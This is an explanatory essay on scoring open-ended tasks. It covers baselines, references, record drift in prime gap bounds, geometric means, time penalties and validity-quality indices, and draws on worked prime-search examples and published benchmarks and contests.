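PrimePages measures expected effort, which has the advantage of giving more credit for an improvement where improvements are harder to make. Effort also gives a designer a common unit for answers of very different sizes, and it can be added up. In a test with a fixed time budget, it measures efficiency, because a solver who searches twice as much in that time can expect about twice the score.

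An effort scale has to assume a method, and the PrimePages formula doesn't account for how slow elliptic curve proofs are. The formula scores a newly qualified prime of 923,120 digits about 700 times as high as the 109,297-digit prime that took Enge and Underwood 220 years of processor time to prove. A new algorithm can also make an effort scale out of date, because the old formula would still give credit for work that nobody has to do any more.

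The alternative is to score an answer by its usefulness. If the task is to speed up a program that a company runs all day, the designer can count the machine time saved. Two tricks that save the same amount then deserve equal credit, even if one took five minutes to find and the other took a month. The scale doesn't depend on the solver's method, and its natural zero is no saving.

Large primes are harder to score this way. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on secret primes. *No, Primes with Millions of Digits Are Not Useful for Cryptography* argues that a couple of thousand digits should be enough for even the most cautious user. Primes with millions of digits would be less secure, because so few are known that an attacker could try each one. There were 26 when the post appeared, and although the list is much longer now, a computer could still try a few thousand quickly. For encryption,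 the 100,000-digit prime is no better than the 50,000-digit one, and a record prime is worse than either.

Chris Caldwell, in *Why do people find these primes?*, gives other reasons for wanting large primes, including glory, tradition, money, collecting rare things, testing hardware and learning how primes are distributed. These reasons would lead to different scales. Someone who wants glory cares mainly about rank. Someone testing hardware benefits from the computing even if it never finds a prime, so for that person usefulness and effort are nearly the same.

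A sponsor can also set the value directly, as EFF does with its prizes. Its award for a prime with a billion digits is 67 per cent larger than the one for a hundred million digits, though finding the larger prime takes about 1,100 times as much computing. EFF pays each award only once, but in any order. If someone won the billion-digit award first, the next person to find a prime of at least a hundred million digits would still receive the smaller award, even if that prime were far below the record.

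For the one-hour prime task, effort is easier to defend than usefulness as a basis for the scale, because nobody needs the primes. But the designer doesn't have to commit to one formula permanently. If the published results include the number of digits from every attempt, anyone can convert them to search effort or doublings later. A score of 0.12 or 0.94 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale.

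## What should the score be compared with, and what happens when the record is broken?

Suppose a designer measures primes by their number of digits, and a solver finds one of 6,000 digits in the one-hour task. To score it, the designer compares that length with a baseline, *y*₀, which earns 0, and a reference, *y*∗, which earns 1 and is often the best known answer. Here the baseline might be the 2,000 digits that a short script built on a mathematics library reaches, and the reference might be 10,000 digits, the best result so far under the same rules.

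| Score | Formula | 6,000 digits | 12,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | *y*/*y*∗ | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Anchored score | (*y* − *y*₀)/(*y*∗ − *y*₀) | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Percentage gap | 100 × (*y*∗ − *y*)/*y*∗ | 40 | −20 |
| Capped anchored score | The anchored score or 1, whichever is smaller | 0.50 | 1 |

The percentage gap is one minus the ratio, so a ratio of 0.60 is a gap of 40 per cent. The ratio is also the anchored score with a baseline of 0. When smaller answers are better, the ratio becomes *y*∗/*y*, but the anchored formula stays the same because both differences change sign.

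A cap of 1 prevents one very high score from dominating an average, but it also gives primes of 12,000 and 50,000 digits the same score. A designer who updates the reference whenever someone beats it doesn't need a cap, because the new record holder scores exactly 1 and everyone else's score drops.

### Weak baselines

The 6,000-digit prime scores 0.33 with a baseline of 4,000 digits, 0.50 with 2,000 and 0.60 with 0. You can see why by writing the anchored score as

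1 − (*y*∗ − *y*)/(*y*∗ − *y*₀).

A lower baseline raises the score of every answer short of the reference, because the same shortfall is divided by a larger number. With a baseline of 0, the library script earns 0.20 for almost no skill. A lower baseline also reduces the scores of answers beyond the reference, so the 12,000-digit prime drops from 1.33 to 1.20.

A weak baseline also pushes strong solvers' scores closer together. Primes of 8,000 and 9,000 digits score 0.80 and 0.90 with a baseline of 0, but 0.33 and 0.67 with a baseline of 7,000. With the stronger baseline, though, any prime with fewer than 7,000 digits gets a negative score, or 0 if the designer doesn't allow negative scores.

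### What optimisation researchers require of a score

Optimisation researchers have argued about these formulas since the 1970s. They often study problems whose best answer would take far too long to find, and they need to judge algorithms that return a good answer instead.

Zemel (1981), in *Measuring the Quality of Approximate Solutions to Zero-One Programming Problems*, criticised the usual percentage error as a measure for problems made up of yes-or-no choices. According to Gutin, Vainshtein and Yeo, in *Domination Analysis of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, Zemel wanted a measure of error that gets smaller as solutions get better, equals 0 for an optimal solution, and stays the same when someone rewrites the problem in an equivalent form.

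The ratio *y*/*y*∗ fails the last requirement, as it did with the arbitrary zero of potential energy. Adding 10,000 to every raw score in the prime example raises the ratio from 6,000/10,000 = 0.60 to 16,000/20,000 = 0.80. The anchored score stays at 0.50 because the baseline also rises by 10,000, to 12,000.

A designer can add a constant to a score without noticing. For example, the prime task gives the solver the first 50 digits. Leaving them out of the count changes the ratio only from 0.600 to 0.598. If the task gave the first 5,000 digits instead, leaving them out would change the ratio from 0.60 to 0.20.

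The constant can also come from describing a problem the other way round. Suppose that, among 100 people, some pairs refuse to work together. You could pick the largest group that contains no such pair, or send home as few people as possible so that no such pair remains. These are the same problem, because the people who stay are the group. *Asymptotic differential approximation ratio* (Demange and Paschos, 1999) gives this as a famous example, under the names "independent set" and "vertex cover".

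Suppose the largest possible group has 20 people and a solver finds a group of 10. The solver scores 10/20 = 0.50 if we count the people in the group. It scores 80/90 = 0.89 if we count the people sent home, because it sent home 90 when 80 would have been enough.

A well-known algorithm for the second version is guaranteed never to send home more than twice as many people as necessary. But Ausiello and Paschos (2005), in *Differential approximation*, point out that in most networks sending everyone home, the worst possible answer, would also meet this guarantee. Hassin and Khuller (2001), in *z-Approximations*, give the same warning about ratios in general.

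No formula that uses only *y* and *y*∗ can fix this. If adding a constant to both numbers must not change the score, the score can depend only on their difference. If changing the unit must not change the score either, falling short by 1 must get the same score as falling short by 1,000. The score could then show whether an answer was below, level with or above the reference, but not by how much.

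Demange and Paschos (1996), in *On an approximation measure founded on the links between optimization and polynomial-approximation*, set out a theory that treats such rewritten problems as equivalent. It led them to a formula with a third number, the value of the worst admissible answer, ω:

(ω − *y*)/(ω − *y*∗).

This differential ratio is the anchored score with the worst answer as its baseline. Any added constant cancels in the subtractions, and any change of unit cancels in the division. The worst group is empty, so the solver scores (10 − 0)/(20 − 0) = 0.50. The worst way to send people home is to send all 100, so the score is (100 − 90)/(100 − 80), also 0.50. Demange and Paschos describe an algorithm with a ratio of 1 − *e* as being, to an extent *e*, "like the most stupid algorithm" and otherwise like the most intelligent one.

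Researchers had used similar formulas before. In 1977 Cornuejols, Fisher and Nemhauser studied where a company should hold its bank accounts so that its cheques take longest to clear. Their baseline was an easily computed value below that of every possible solution. Ausiello and Paschos show that, of all such baselines, the worst solution's value gives the strictest score. This generalizes the point about weak baselines.

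Even the strictest of these baselines can be very lenient. The colouring problem is to colour the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that no two linked points share a colour. The worst solution gives every point its own colour. Ausiello and Paschos report an algorithm that guarantees a differential ratio of 289/360, or about 0.80. In a network of 1,000 points that needs only 10 colours, a solution with 205 colours would satisfy that guarantee but score 0.05 by the ordinary ratio.

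The worst answer can also be hard to find. If the task is to find the shortest tour of some towns, the worst answer is the longest tour, which is just as hard to find.

In the prime task, the worst admissible answer has only about 50 digits, so the differential ratio would be almost the same as *y*/*y*∗. The library script is a more useful baseline. It still satisfies Zemel's requirement if the designer measures the script's result the same way as everyone else's and doesn't fix the number 2,000 in the formula.

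Gutin and colleagues prefer the domination ratio, the share of all possible solutions that are no better than the one found. In their example, the 12 possible tours of five towns have lengths 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9, 9, 11, 11, 12, 14 and 14. The tour of length 7 is at least as good as 8 of the 12, so it scores 8/12 = 0.67. The ordinary ratio gives 4/7 = 0.57, and the differential ratio gives (14 − 7)/(14 − 4) = 0.70. The domination ratio depends only on the order of the solutions, so rewriting the problem doesn't change it if that order stays the same. But it is useless for a prime search, where every answer would score 0 because only finitely many primes are smaller than any given prime and infinitely many are larger.

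Zemel proved that suitable measures exist for every class of yes-or-no problems, and that any two differ only by an order-preserving rescaling. A designer therefore still has to choose the spacing between scores. The theory also assumes that a best answer exists. In an unbounded-answer task, *y*∗ can only be a result somebody has reached or a standard somebody has set.

### Choosing the reference

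| Reference | What a score of 1 means | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Best known answer | Level with the record | It changes, and may come from a much larger budget |
| Proved bound | Nothing better is possible | It may be far out of reach, or may not exist |
| Human expert with the same budget | As good as that person's result | Experts are expensive and their results vary |
| Fixed strong program | As good as that program | A solver who has the program can simply run it |

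A proved bound, as in the kissing problem, has the clearest meaning, and later proofs can only raise an answer's score. But a low score may be due to a poor bound rather than a poor answer. *Assessment of approximate algorithms* (1986) describes cases of a plant-location problem where the relative gap between the optimum and a standard upper bound approaches 1. If a designer scored answers in these cases as 1 minus their relative gap from that bound, even a perfect answer would score close to 0. The paper warns that a plausible reference value can still lead to disputable conclusions.

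A score is easy to explain when it is compared with a human expert's result, and METR's RE-Bench takes its reference solutions from experts. But in a prime search, what one expert finds in an hour depends partly on luck, so the designer would need several experts or several attempts. A later group of experts might also do better because their tools had improved. A stronger human reference, such as the Atari world records, lowers the scores of systems that haven't changed.

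For the prime task, a fixed program is the most practical reference. The designer could write one that uses Proth's theorem, run it on 20 random strings, and take the median length as *y*∗. If the test later moves to a machine eight times as fast, the designer can rerun the program. Its primes should be about twice as long, as should those of a solver who uses the same method, so the ratio stays roughly the same. The designer has to keep the program private, or a solver could score 1 by running it. Once the program is public, it works better as a baseline than as a reference.

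### A record with a much larger budget

Durant's record prime took nearly a year to find. A 10,000-digit prime found in an hour scores 0.00024 against it, and a 20,000-digit prime found in the same time scores 0.00049. The solver who found the larger prime probably used a much cleverer or faster method, but both scores round to 0.000 to three decimal places.

The designer can sometimes scale a record down to the test's time limit. Enge and Underwood's proof for a prime of 109,297 digits took 220 years of processor time, or about 1.9 million hours. The time grows roughly as the fourth power of the length, so one hour should be enough for a prime about 1/37 as long, or roughly 2,900 digits. Enge's single-core timings suggest a similar length for one hour.

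A solver who proves an ordinary 2,900-digit prime in the hour is therefore using the processor about as well as the record holders did. That solver would score 0.027 against the unadjusted record. The adjustment works here because one method accounts for nearly all the time, and Enge has published how its running time grows. Few other tasks have such a reliable rule for adjusting the record, so a designer should usually look for a record set under the same budget, or run a program to create one.

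### Five records in a few days

A record can also improve so quickly that a score is out of date within a week. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by at most 70 million. Mathematicians soon lowered this bound to 600 and then, in a collaboration called Polymath8, to 246. The bound can't go below 2, because every prime after 2 is odd, so this task does strictly have a best possible answer. If the unproved twin prime conjecture is true, that answer is 2.

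The bound stayed at 246 for twelve years, until Stadlmann (2026) lowered it to 240 in *Bounded gaps between primes*. The computer scientist Shiva Kintali reached 236 with the help of several AI systems, the company Axiom Math reached 212, Anthropic reached 188, and OpenAI reached 186 with its model GPT-6 Astra. All the dates in the table except Anthropic's come from MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*. The last column shows each bound divided by 240, because smaller is better.

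| Bound | Who proved it | Date | Score of 240 against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 246 | Polymath8 | 2014 | 1.025 |
| 240 | Stadlmann | 31 August 2026 | 1.000 |
| 236 | Kintali | 1 September 2026 | 0.983 |
| 212 | Axiom Math | 3 September 2026 | 0.883 |
| 188 | Anthropic | 3 September 2026 | 0.783 |
| 186 | OpenAI | 30 August 2026 | 0.775 |

Stadlmann's theorem broke a twelve-year-old record by lowering the bound from 246 to 240, but within days it scored 0.775 against a new reference of 186. An anchored score with Zhang's 70 million as its baseline would have hidden these changes, because with 186 as the reference, 246 and 240 would both score 0.999999.

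The dates are out of order because OpenAI's paper is dated 30 August, but the company didn't announce the result until 3 September. Weijie Su, who did the work at OpenAI, told 韩 (2026, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*) that an internal version of the model had first improved on 246 on 15 August. So on 2 September, the best answer known to the public was 236, while people at OpenAI knew of 186. A designer who scores against "the best known answer" has to specify whether a record counts from its discovery, the date on the paper or its publication.

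Solvers can also be unaware of the latest record. *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* (Song and Yue, 2026), submitted on 4 September, gives another proof of 236 and compares it with Stadlmann's 240. The result scores 1.017 against Stadlmann's but 0.788 against OpenAI's, which was already public when the paper was submitted.

The ratios are a poor guide to the work involved. The method behind these bounds starts from a pattern of whole numbers, and the bound is the length of the shortest suitable pattern. A pattern of 50 numbers gives 246 and one of 49 gives 240, so Stadlmann's step from 246 to 240 was the smallest improvement the method allows. Stadlmann presented it as a proof of concept and believed that the same technique could go further with more time and computing power. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), the result of 212 built on Stadlmann's work. Su said that the last step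 at OpenAI, from 188 to 186, took the most effort, although it improves the ratio by only about 1 per cent.

Su expected other researchers to beat 186 soon. Lewulis's October paper, *Clusters of primes revisited* (2026), mentions no later improvement, but it gives an even larger example of drift, in the bound for three consecutive primes instead of two. Polymath8 had reached 398,130, and Stadlmann lowered this to 396,504 in 2025. Lewulis proved 31,140, which scores 12.7 against the 2025 record. By the time the paper came out, another preprint had reached 20,370, against which Lewulis's result scores 0.65.

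### Freezing the reference

Comparing scores from different dates can be misleading because the record may have changed in between. Suppose one system proved a bound of 240 in early August and scored 1.025 against the record of 246. Another proved a bound of 200 in October and scored 0.93 against the new record of 186. The second result is much better, but a table that copies both published scores would rank it lower.

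The simplest remedy is to freeze the reference and date it, as in "0.60 against the references of June 2026", so that a score means the same thing in later years. In *Bounded gaps between primes*, Morrison similarly fixes the reference in a test problem for the proof checker Lean by writing 246 into the statement that a solver must prove. A proof of 186 also solves the problem, since any gap of at most 186 is at most 246, but it gets no more credit than a proof of 246 because the problem is pass-or-fail. An uncapped ratio would give it 246/186 = 1.32.

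Scores against a frozen reference become harder to interpret as systems improve. If every new system scores between 5 and 8, the scores still rank them correctly, but 1 no longer marks a level that anyone cares about. The designer can then publish new references and re-score every old result against them. For a single task, this never changes the order, because it multiplies all the ratios, or all the anchored scores if the baseline is unchanged, by the same positive number.

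Re-scoring is easy if the designer has kept the raw scores. A designer who has only the published ratios can multiply each by the old reference and divide by the new reference. Converting anchored scores also requires the old baseline. Capped scores may be impossible to convert, because a score of 1 could have come from any answer at or beyond the old reference.

### How a broken record can reverse a ranking

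When a designer divides each score by the task's record and averages the results, a new record can change which system comes first. Suppose system A scores 10 on one task and 40 on another, while system B scores 20 and 10, and the records are 20 and 40. A leads with an average of 0.75 to B's 0.63. If someone else raises the second record to 400, A's average falls to 0.30 and B's to 0.51, so B leads even though neither system's scores have changed.

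| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios with records 20 and 40 | 0.50 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Ratios with records 20 and 400 | 0.50 and 0.10 | 1.00 and 0.025 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.5125 |

A was ahead of B and is now behind, although neither system has produced a new answer. Dividing by the record weights each task by the inverse of its record. At first, each raw point on the second task was worth 1/40, so A's 30-point lead there outweighed B's lead on the first task. After the new record, each point is worth 1/400. A falls behind B as soon as the record on the second task passes 60.

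This matters most for a collection of tasks with no largest answer, because some records will be old and well tested while others are a few weeks old. When someone greatly improves a record that had received little work, that task then contributes almost nothing to the average. Freezing the references prevents the reversal, but the ranking then depends on when the designer froze them.

The geometric mean avoids this problem. For two tasks, you multiply the two ratios and take the square root. A's geometric mean is 0.71 with the old records and 0.22 with the new ones, while B's falls from 0.50 to 0.16. A's is 1.41 times B's in both cases. The records contribute the same factor, 1/√(*y*₁∗ × *y*₂∗), to both systems' means, so it cancels when you divide one mean by the other.

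Philip Fleming and John Wallace recommended the geometric mean for computer benchmarks in 1986, in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*. Benchmarkers often divided a computer's running times by those of a reference machine and averaged the results. Fleming and Wallace showed that the choice of reference machine could change which computer looked fastest with an ordinary average, but not with the geometric mean.

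The geometric mean has a serious problem with zeros. A solver who scores 0.9 on nine tasks and 0 on the tenth gets 0 overall, while one who scores 0.01 on all ten gets 0.01. In the prime task, a single mistake in the proof file can produce a zero. Replacing zeros with a small number doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the number chosen. The first solver gets 0.46 if the replacement is 0.001 and 0.23 if it is 0.000001.

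It also doesn't protect against a change of baseline. In the example of A and B, suppose the designer uses anchored scores and raises the first task's baseline from 0 to 8. A is now 2 points above the baseline and B is 12 points above it. Multiplying by their results on the second task gives 2 × 40 = 80 for A and 12 × 10 = 120 for B, so B moves ahead. An answer below the baseline causes a worse problem, because its score is negative and the geometric mean may then be undefined.

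Finally, the geometric mean treats every doubling alike. Going from 100 digits to 200 on one task makes up for falling from 20,000 to 10,000 on another, though the first change may reflect a moment's work and the second most of an hour's. James E. Smith objected in 1988 that a geometric mean of running times doesn't follow the total time, which is what a user waits for. A designer who cares about a real total, such as machine hours saved, should add up the raw quantities without normalising them.

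### Performance profiles

In 2002, Elizabeth Dolan and Jorge Moré proposed a way to avoid averaging in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*. For each task, you find the best result among the solvers you are comparing and the factor by which every other solver falls short of it. A solver's profile is a curve showing, for each factor, the share of tasks on which the solver came within that factor of the best.

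When only A and B are compared, A has the best result on the second task and is within a factor of 2 of the best on the first. B has the best result on the first task and is within a factor of 4 of the best on the second. At a factor of 1, both curves are at 50 per cent. A's curve reaches 100 per cent at a factor of 2 and B's at a factor of 4, so A's curve is never below B's. The method can also handle a complete failure, because the failed task never counts towards the solver's share.

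However, the curves depend on which other systems are in the comparison. If we add a system C that scores 1 on the first task and 400 on the second, A is now within a factor of 10 of the best score on the second task, and B within a factor of 40. At a factor of 1, B's curve is at 50 per cent and A's is at 0. A's curve is higher only from a factor of 10 upwards. Someone who looks at the left end of the graph, which shows how often each system was best, would now prefer B.

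A performance profile shows how solvers compare with the best one on each task. In *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (2016), Nicholas Gould and Jennifer Scott warned that a profile can mislead people who use it to rank the solvers below the winner. They advise comparing solvers two at a time if that order matters. A designer could instead measure every solver against the same fixed references, so that adding another solver would not change the existing curves.

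## How should time, length and other secondary criteria count?

Suppose two solvers each find a 6,000-digit prime in the one-hour task, one after five minutes and the other after 59. Both get the same score, because only the number of digits counts. A designer who thinks the faster solver did better can make time a secondary criterion in four ways.

| Device | Example in a prime search | What it encourages |
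|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | A prime found after 60 minutes doesn't count | Using the whole hour |
| Subtraction | Each hour costs 100 digits | Stopping when another hour would add fewer than 100 digits |
| Multiplying factor | Each hour cuts the score by 10 per cent | Stopping when another hour would add less than about a tenth to the length |
| Tie-break | Of two primes of equal length, the one found sooner wins | Searching for one more digit, however long it takes |

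### Hard limits

OpenAI set hard limits on size and time in Parameter Golf, a contest it ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Participants trained a small language model, and the score was the average number of bits the model used to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower was better. OpenAI's terms required the model and its training code to fit into 16 MB and limited training to ten minutes on eight H100 graphics processors. A contest guide on the documentation site Mintlify lists a separate ten-minute limit for evaluation. A new record also had to beat the old one by a set margin, with statistical evidence that the gain wasn't luck.

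*Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analysed 1,810 submissions to a contest that limited models to 16 MB. Smaller models got no extra credit, so participants treated the limit as space to fill. Storing each weight in 6 bits instead of 8 freed about 4 MB, which they used to widen the layers and add two more. They used up evaluation time in the same way. Giving the model more of the preceding text before each prediction took 16 times as many passes through the model, but it improved the score (lower is better) by 0.032 without changing the model. Over the whole contest, the best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058.

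A time limit is harder to apply fairly when people use different machines. The Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia, allows each program 70,000/*T* hours, where *T* is the machine's score on a standard speed test. That is about 49 hours on a test machine that scores 1,427, and half as long on one twice as fast. Finishing well within the limit does not improve a program's score. Programs may also use at most 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk, and no graphics processor.

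The designer can also swap the quantity that has a limit with the one that is scored. In a 2019 contest described in *MicroNet for Efficient Language Modeling* (2020), a model's perplexity, which is lower when it predicts text better, had to be below 35 but didn't otherwise count. The score was the model's storage divided by 159 million plus its arithmetic operations divided by 318 million, and lower was better. A contestant whose model reached a perplexity of 30 could therefore improve their score by making it smaller and less accurate. The same swap turns the prime task into "find a prime of at least 10,000 digits as fast as you can". This score has a lower bound because no search can take less than zero time.

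### Subtractions

The Hutter Prize adds the length of the program to the length of the compressed text, so more code is worth including only if it saves more bytes than it takes up. The rule also blocks the trivial answer of hiding the text inside the program. A large language model could predict the text well, but its weights would count towards the total and could easily take up more space than the text.

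Program size and compressed text size are both measured in bytes, so it is easy to defend a choice of how to weigh them against each other. Hours and digits have no common unit, so the designer has to choose how many digits an hour is worth, and some choices have no effect on when a solver should stop.

**If the main score has no limit, subtracting a penalty with a maximum size leaves a net score that also has no limit.** Let *P* be the largest possible penalty. For any target *M*, some answer has a main score above *M* + *P*, so its net score is above *M* even after the full penalty.

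For example, suppose a solver's longest prime after *t* hours has 1000·*t*^(1/3) digits, in line with the rule that eight times the computing time doubles the length. The designer subtracts 100 digits from the score for each hour, up to a maximum of 2,000, so the penalty stops growing after 20 hours. The best net score in those 20 hours is about 1,217, but a solver that runs for 34 hours in total gets 1,240, and the score keeps rising from there.

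**A steady charge with no maximum can stop the search, if the main score grows slowly enough.** Without the cap, the net score is

1000·*t*^(1/3) − 100·*t*.

At time *t*, the prime is growing by (1000/3)·*t*^(−2/3) digits an hour. This rate falls to the hourly charge of 100 when *t*^(2/3) = 10/3, which gives *t* = (10/3)^(3/2), or about 6.1 hours. The net score rises until then and falls afterwards, so this is the best time to stop. The prime then has about 1,826 digits, the total charge is about 609, and the net score is about 1,217. After about 31.6 hours, the total charge would exceed the number of digits.

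The penalty works because the score's rate of growth falls towards zero. In the Atari games that an agent never lost, however, the score grew in proportion to time. In such a game, a constant penalty per unit of time would give the agent no reason to stop if it were below the agent's scoring rate, and no reason to start if it were above that rate.

If the main score is the prime itself instead of its number of digits, the net score after *t* hours is roughly 10^(1000·*t*^(1/3)) − 100·*t*. The prime grows by about 768·*t*^(−2/3)·10^(1000·*t*^(1/3)) an hour. This rate is lowest in the first instant of the search, when it is about 7.5 billion an hour, so a penalty of 100 an hour never makes stopping worthwhile. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the growth rate eventually exceeds any fixed penalty.

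A capped penalty can still work when the main score is also capped. In the 2025 Google Code Golf Championship, contestants wrote short programs to solve 400 visual puzzles. A correct program earned 2,500 points minus its length in bytes, with a minimum of 1 point (Kohei, Jokrasa and THUNDER THUNDER, 2025, *Parallel Sampling & Rule-based Prompt Generation for Code Golf*). Each byte saved was worth one point for any program up to 2,499 bytes long. Beyond that, extra length no longer lowered the score, but it couldn't raise it either.

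### Multiplying factors

Under a factor that cuts the score by 10 per cent every hour, the solver in the example should stop after about 3.2 hours, with about 1,468 digits and a net score of about 1,052. A solver who finds primes ten times as long in the same time should also stop after about 3.2 hours, because the factor takes the same percentage from both. Under the fixed deduction of 100 digits an hour, the stronger solver should stop after about 192 hours. A factor therefore suits a designer who wants all solvers to spend about the same time.

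A factor that keeps shrinking can limit even a score based on the prime itself, though it would take about 71 years to stop the search. If the factor has a minimum, such as one half, multiplying by it still leaves the score unlimited.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, where AI systems found and repaired software flaws, discouraged guessing by scaling each team's total score by the accuracy of its submissions (*SoK*, 2026). The same drop in accuracy loses more points for a team with a larger total, so that team has more reason to hold back a doubtful answer. Two teams had much lower accuracy than the rest, mostly because of bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges.

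A badly chosen factor can make a trivial answer win. Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge*, tested 117 compression programs and reported a measure called the Weissman score. It compares a program with gzip, a standard compressor:

(*R*/*R*₀) × log(*T*₀ + 1)/log(*T* + 1),

where *R* is the original size divided by the compressed size, *T* is the total time, and *R*₀ and *T*₀ are gzip's values. Suppose gzip takes 10 seconds and shrinks the files to a third of their size. A program that takes equally long and shrinks them to a sixth scores 2. A program that merely copies the files in 0.1 seconds scores 8.4, because the second fraction grows without limit as *T* approaches zero.

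The unit of time matters too. A program that takes 100 seconds has to compress about 1.9 times as well as gzip to match its score. If the formula used minutes, it would have to compress about 6.4 times as well.

The Weissman score did little harm here, because Ribeiro and colleagues treated compression as the primary measure and also published the times. They marked every program that no other program beat on size or time without doing worse on the other. Designers can do the same when they have no good reason to prefer a particular trade-off between the criteria, though they then get a group of winners instead of a single ranking.

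### Tie-breaks

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) ranks teams by the number of problems they solve in five hours, and breaks ties by lowest total time. Only solved problems count toward this total. Each adds the minutes from the start of the contest to its first accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for each earlier rejected submission, except those that failed to compile. If teams are still tied, the one whose last accepted submission came earliest ranks higher.

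Trying another problem can therefore never lower a team's rank, however many submissions the judges reject. But the order of work matters, because each problem's clock starts at the beginning of the contest. Suppose one problem takes 10 minutes and another takes 60. Solving the short one first gives a total of 10 + 70 = 80 minutes, and solving it second gives 60 + 70 = 130. Careful testing also adds more to the total early in the contest. If a team is going to solve five more problems, spending four extra minutes on the next one delays all five and adds 20 minutes, as much as a rejected submission does.

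Tie-breaks work in ICPC because many teams solve the same number of problems. In a prime search, two solvers will rarely find primes of the same length, so one with 6,001 digits after 59 minutes would beat one with 6,000 after five minutes. The designer could create ties by rounding lengths down to the nearest thousand digits. A solver who had just passed 6,000 would then have a reason to stop, unless 7,000 was within reach.

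### Normalise first or subtract first?

If a score both subtracts a penalty for time and divides by a reference value, the order of the two steps can change the ranking. Suppose solver A finds a 6,000-digit prime in one hour and solver B finds a 9,000-digit prime in three hours. The designer can subtract 1,000 digits per hour and then divide by the record length, or divide first and then subtract 0.10 per hour. With a record of 10,000 digits, both methods give A 0.50 and B 0.60. If the record rises to 20,000 digits, the first method still ranks B higher (0.30 to 0.25), but the second ranks A higher (0.20 to 0.15).

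| Record | Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Either | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 20,000 | Subtract, then normalise | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 20,000 | Normalise, then subtract | 0.20 | 0.15 |

A time penalty of 0.10 was equivalent to 1,000 digits under the old record and is equivalent to 2,000 under the new one, so somebody else's discovery has doubled the penalty in digits and put A ahead. Subtracting the penalty before dividing by the record keeps it fixed in digits. Dividing first keeps it at the same share of the record on every task, which is convenient when a test combines tasks with different units, but the designer should then freeze the reference values.

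The order also matters when the score is capped at 1. Suppose a solver finds a 20,000-digit prime in eight hours, the record is 10,000 digits, and the time penalty is 0.8. If the designer subtracts the penalty before capping, the score is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, which the cap reduces to 1. If the designer normalises and caps first, the score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Capping first means that a solver gains nothing by searching beyond the record, so even a small penalty is enough to stop the search there.

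### Credit for progress along the way

Instead of charging for time, a designer can give credit for having a good answer early. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, do this in AgenticBBO-Bench, an October 2026 benchmark for black-box optimisation. In these tasks an AI agent can try a candidate and see its result, but it can't see the formula behind the result. If *q*ⱼ is the normalised quality of the best answer after attempt *j*, and the agent has *B* attempts, the score is

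0.7 × (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*_B)/*B* + 0.3 × *q*_B.

The average over all attempts gets 70 per cent of the weight, and the final result gets the other 30. With 100 attempts, an improvement on the first counts in full, one on the fifty-first counts for 65 per cent, and one on the last counts for about 31 per cent. An agent that reaches a quality of 0.60 at once and never improves scores 0.60. One that stays at 0 for 50 attempts and then reaches 0.90 scores 0.585, despite its much better final answer. That weighting makes sense when each attempt is an expensive experiment that someone may cut short. It would be wrong for a record prime search, where only the final answer matters.

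Chen and colleagues normalise each result before averaging. The best starting result gets 0, and the final result of a standard statistical optimiser usually gets 0.6. When the best possible result is unknown, scores for better answers approach 1 without reaching it. An agent that improves on the start by twice as much as the optimiser gets 0.91, and one that improves three times as much gets 0.98. One enormous answer on the last attempt can therefore add at most about 0.31, whereas it could outweigh everything before it if the raw results were averaged first.

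Only evaluated candidates count as attempts, so an agent can reason, run code and submit invalid candidates without adding to its count. It therefore has good reason to compute for a long time before each attempt. The score measures how well an agent uses experiments, but it is a poor measure of how much time or other resources the agent uses.

### Combining validity with quality

A solver that handles many instances of a problem may produce some excellent answers and some invalid ones. *HeuriGym* (2025) is a benchmark in which language models write programs for nine practical problems, such as assigning airline crews to flights. Yield is the share of instances with a valid answer. Quality is the average, over the valid answers only, of the expert's cost divided by the model's cost, with each ratio capped at 1. The Quality-Yield Index is their harmonic mean:

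2 × Quality × Yield/(Quality + Yield).

The formula is undefined if no answer is valid. *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement* (2026) uses the same index and sets it to 0 in that case.

The index is low when either part is low, so a model can't do well by solving one instance perfectly and failing the rest. In *HeuriGym*'s experiments, sampling more randomly from the models gave better answers but fewer valid ones. The index can be hard to interpret, though, because a score of 0.62 could come from 62 per cent quality on 62 per cent of the instances or from expert quality on 45 per cent of them.

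The index can also reward a failure. Suppose a program gives valid answers on nine of ten instances, each with a quality of 0.5. Its index is 0.64. If it then produces a valid answer of quality 0.1 on the tenth, yield rises to 1 but quality falls to 0.46, and the index drops to 0.63. The program would score higher by submitting an invalid answer. Multiplying quality by yield avoids this. The product is the average quality with every invalid answer counted as 0, so a valid answer can never lower it.

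### Should a broken rule cost points or void the answer?

A deduction lets solvers break a rule in exchange for a lower score. Suppose the prime task deducted 100 digits for each hour over the limit. By searching for eight hours instead of one, a solver could nearly double a 10,000-digit result and lose only 700 digits. Everyone who understood this would run over, and a solver who kept to the hour would lose to them. Deductions suit things that the designer is willing to let solvers have in exchange for part of their score. Parameter Golf allowed a trade of this kind with training data, which a model could use during evaluation only if the data fitted into the 16 MB along with everything else.

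The designer should void an answer if breaking a rule makes it worthless as evidence of ability. If the task is to find a large prime, a composite number fails completely, and a prime from someone else's computer shows nothing about the solver. Ribeiro and colleagues required every program to restore all sixteen files exactly, and they marked a program's overall result as invalid if it failed on even one. This is strict, but few people would want a compressor that sometimes destroys a file.

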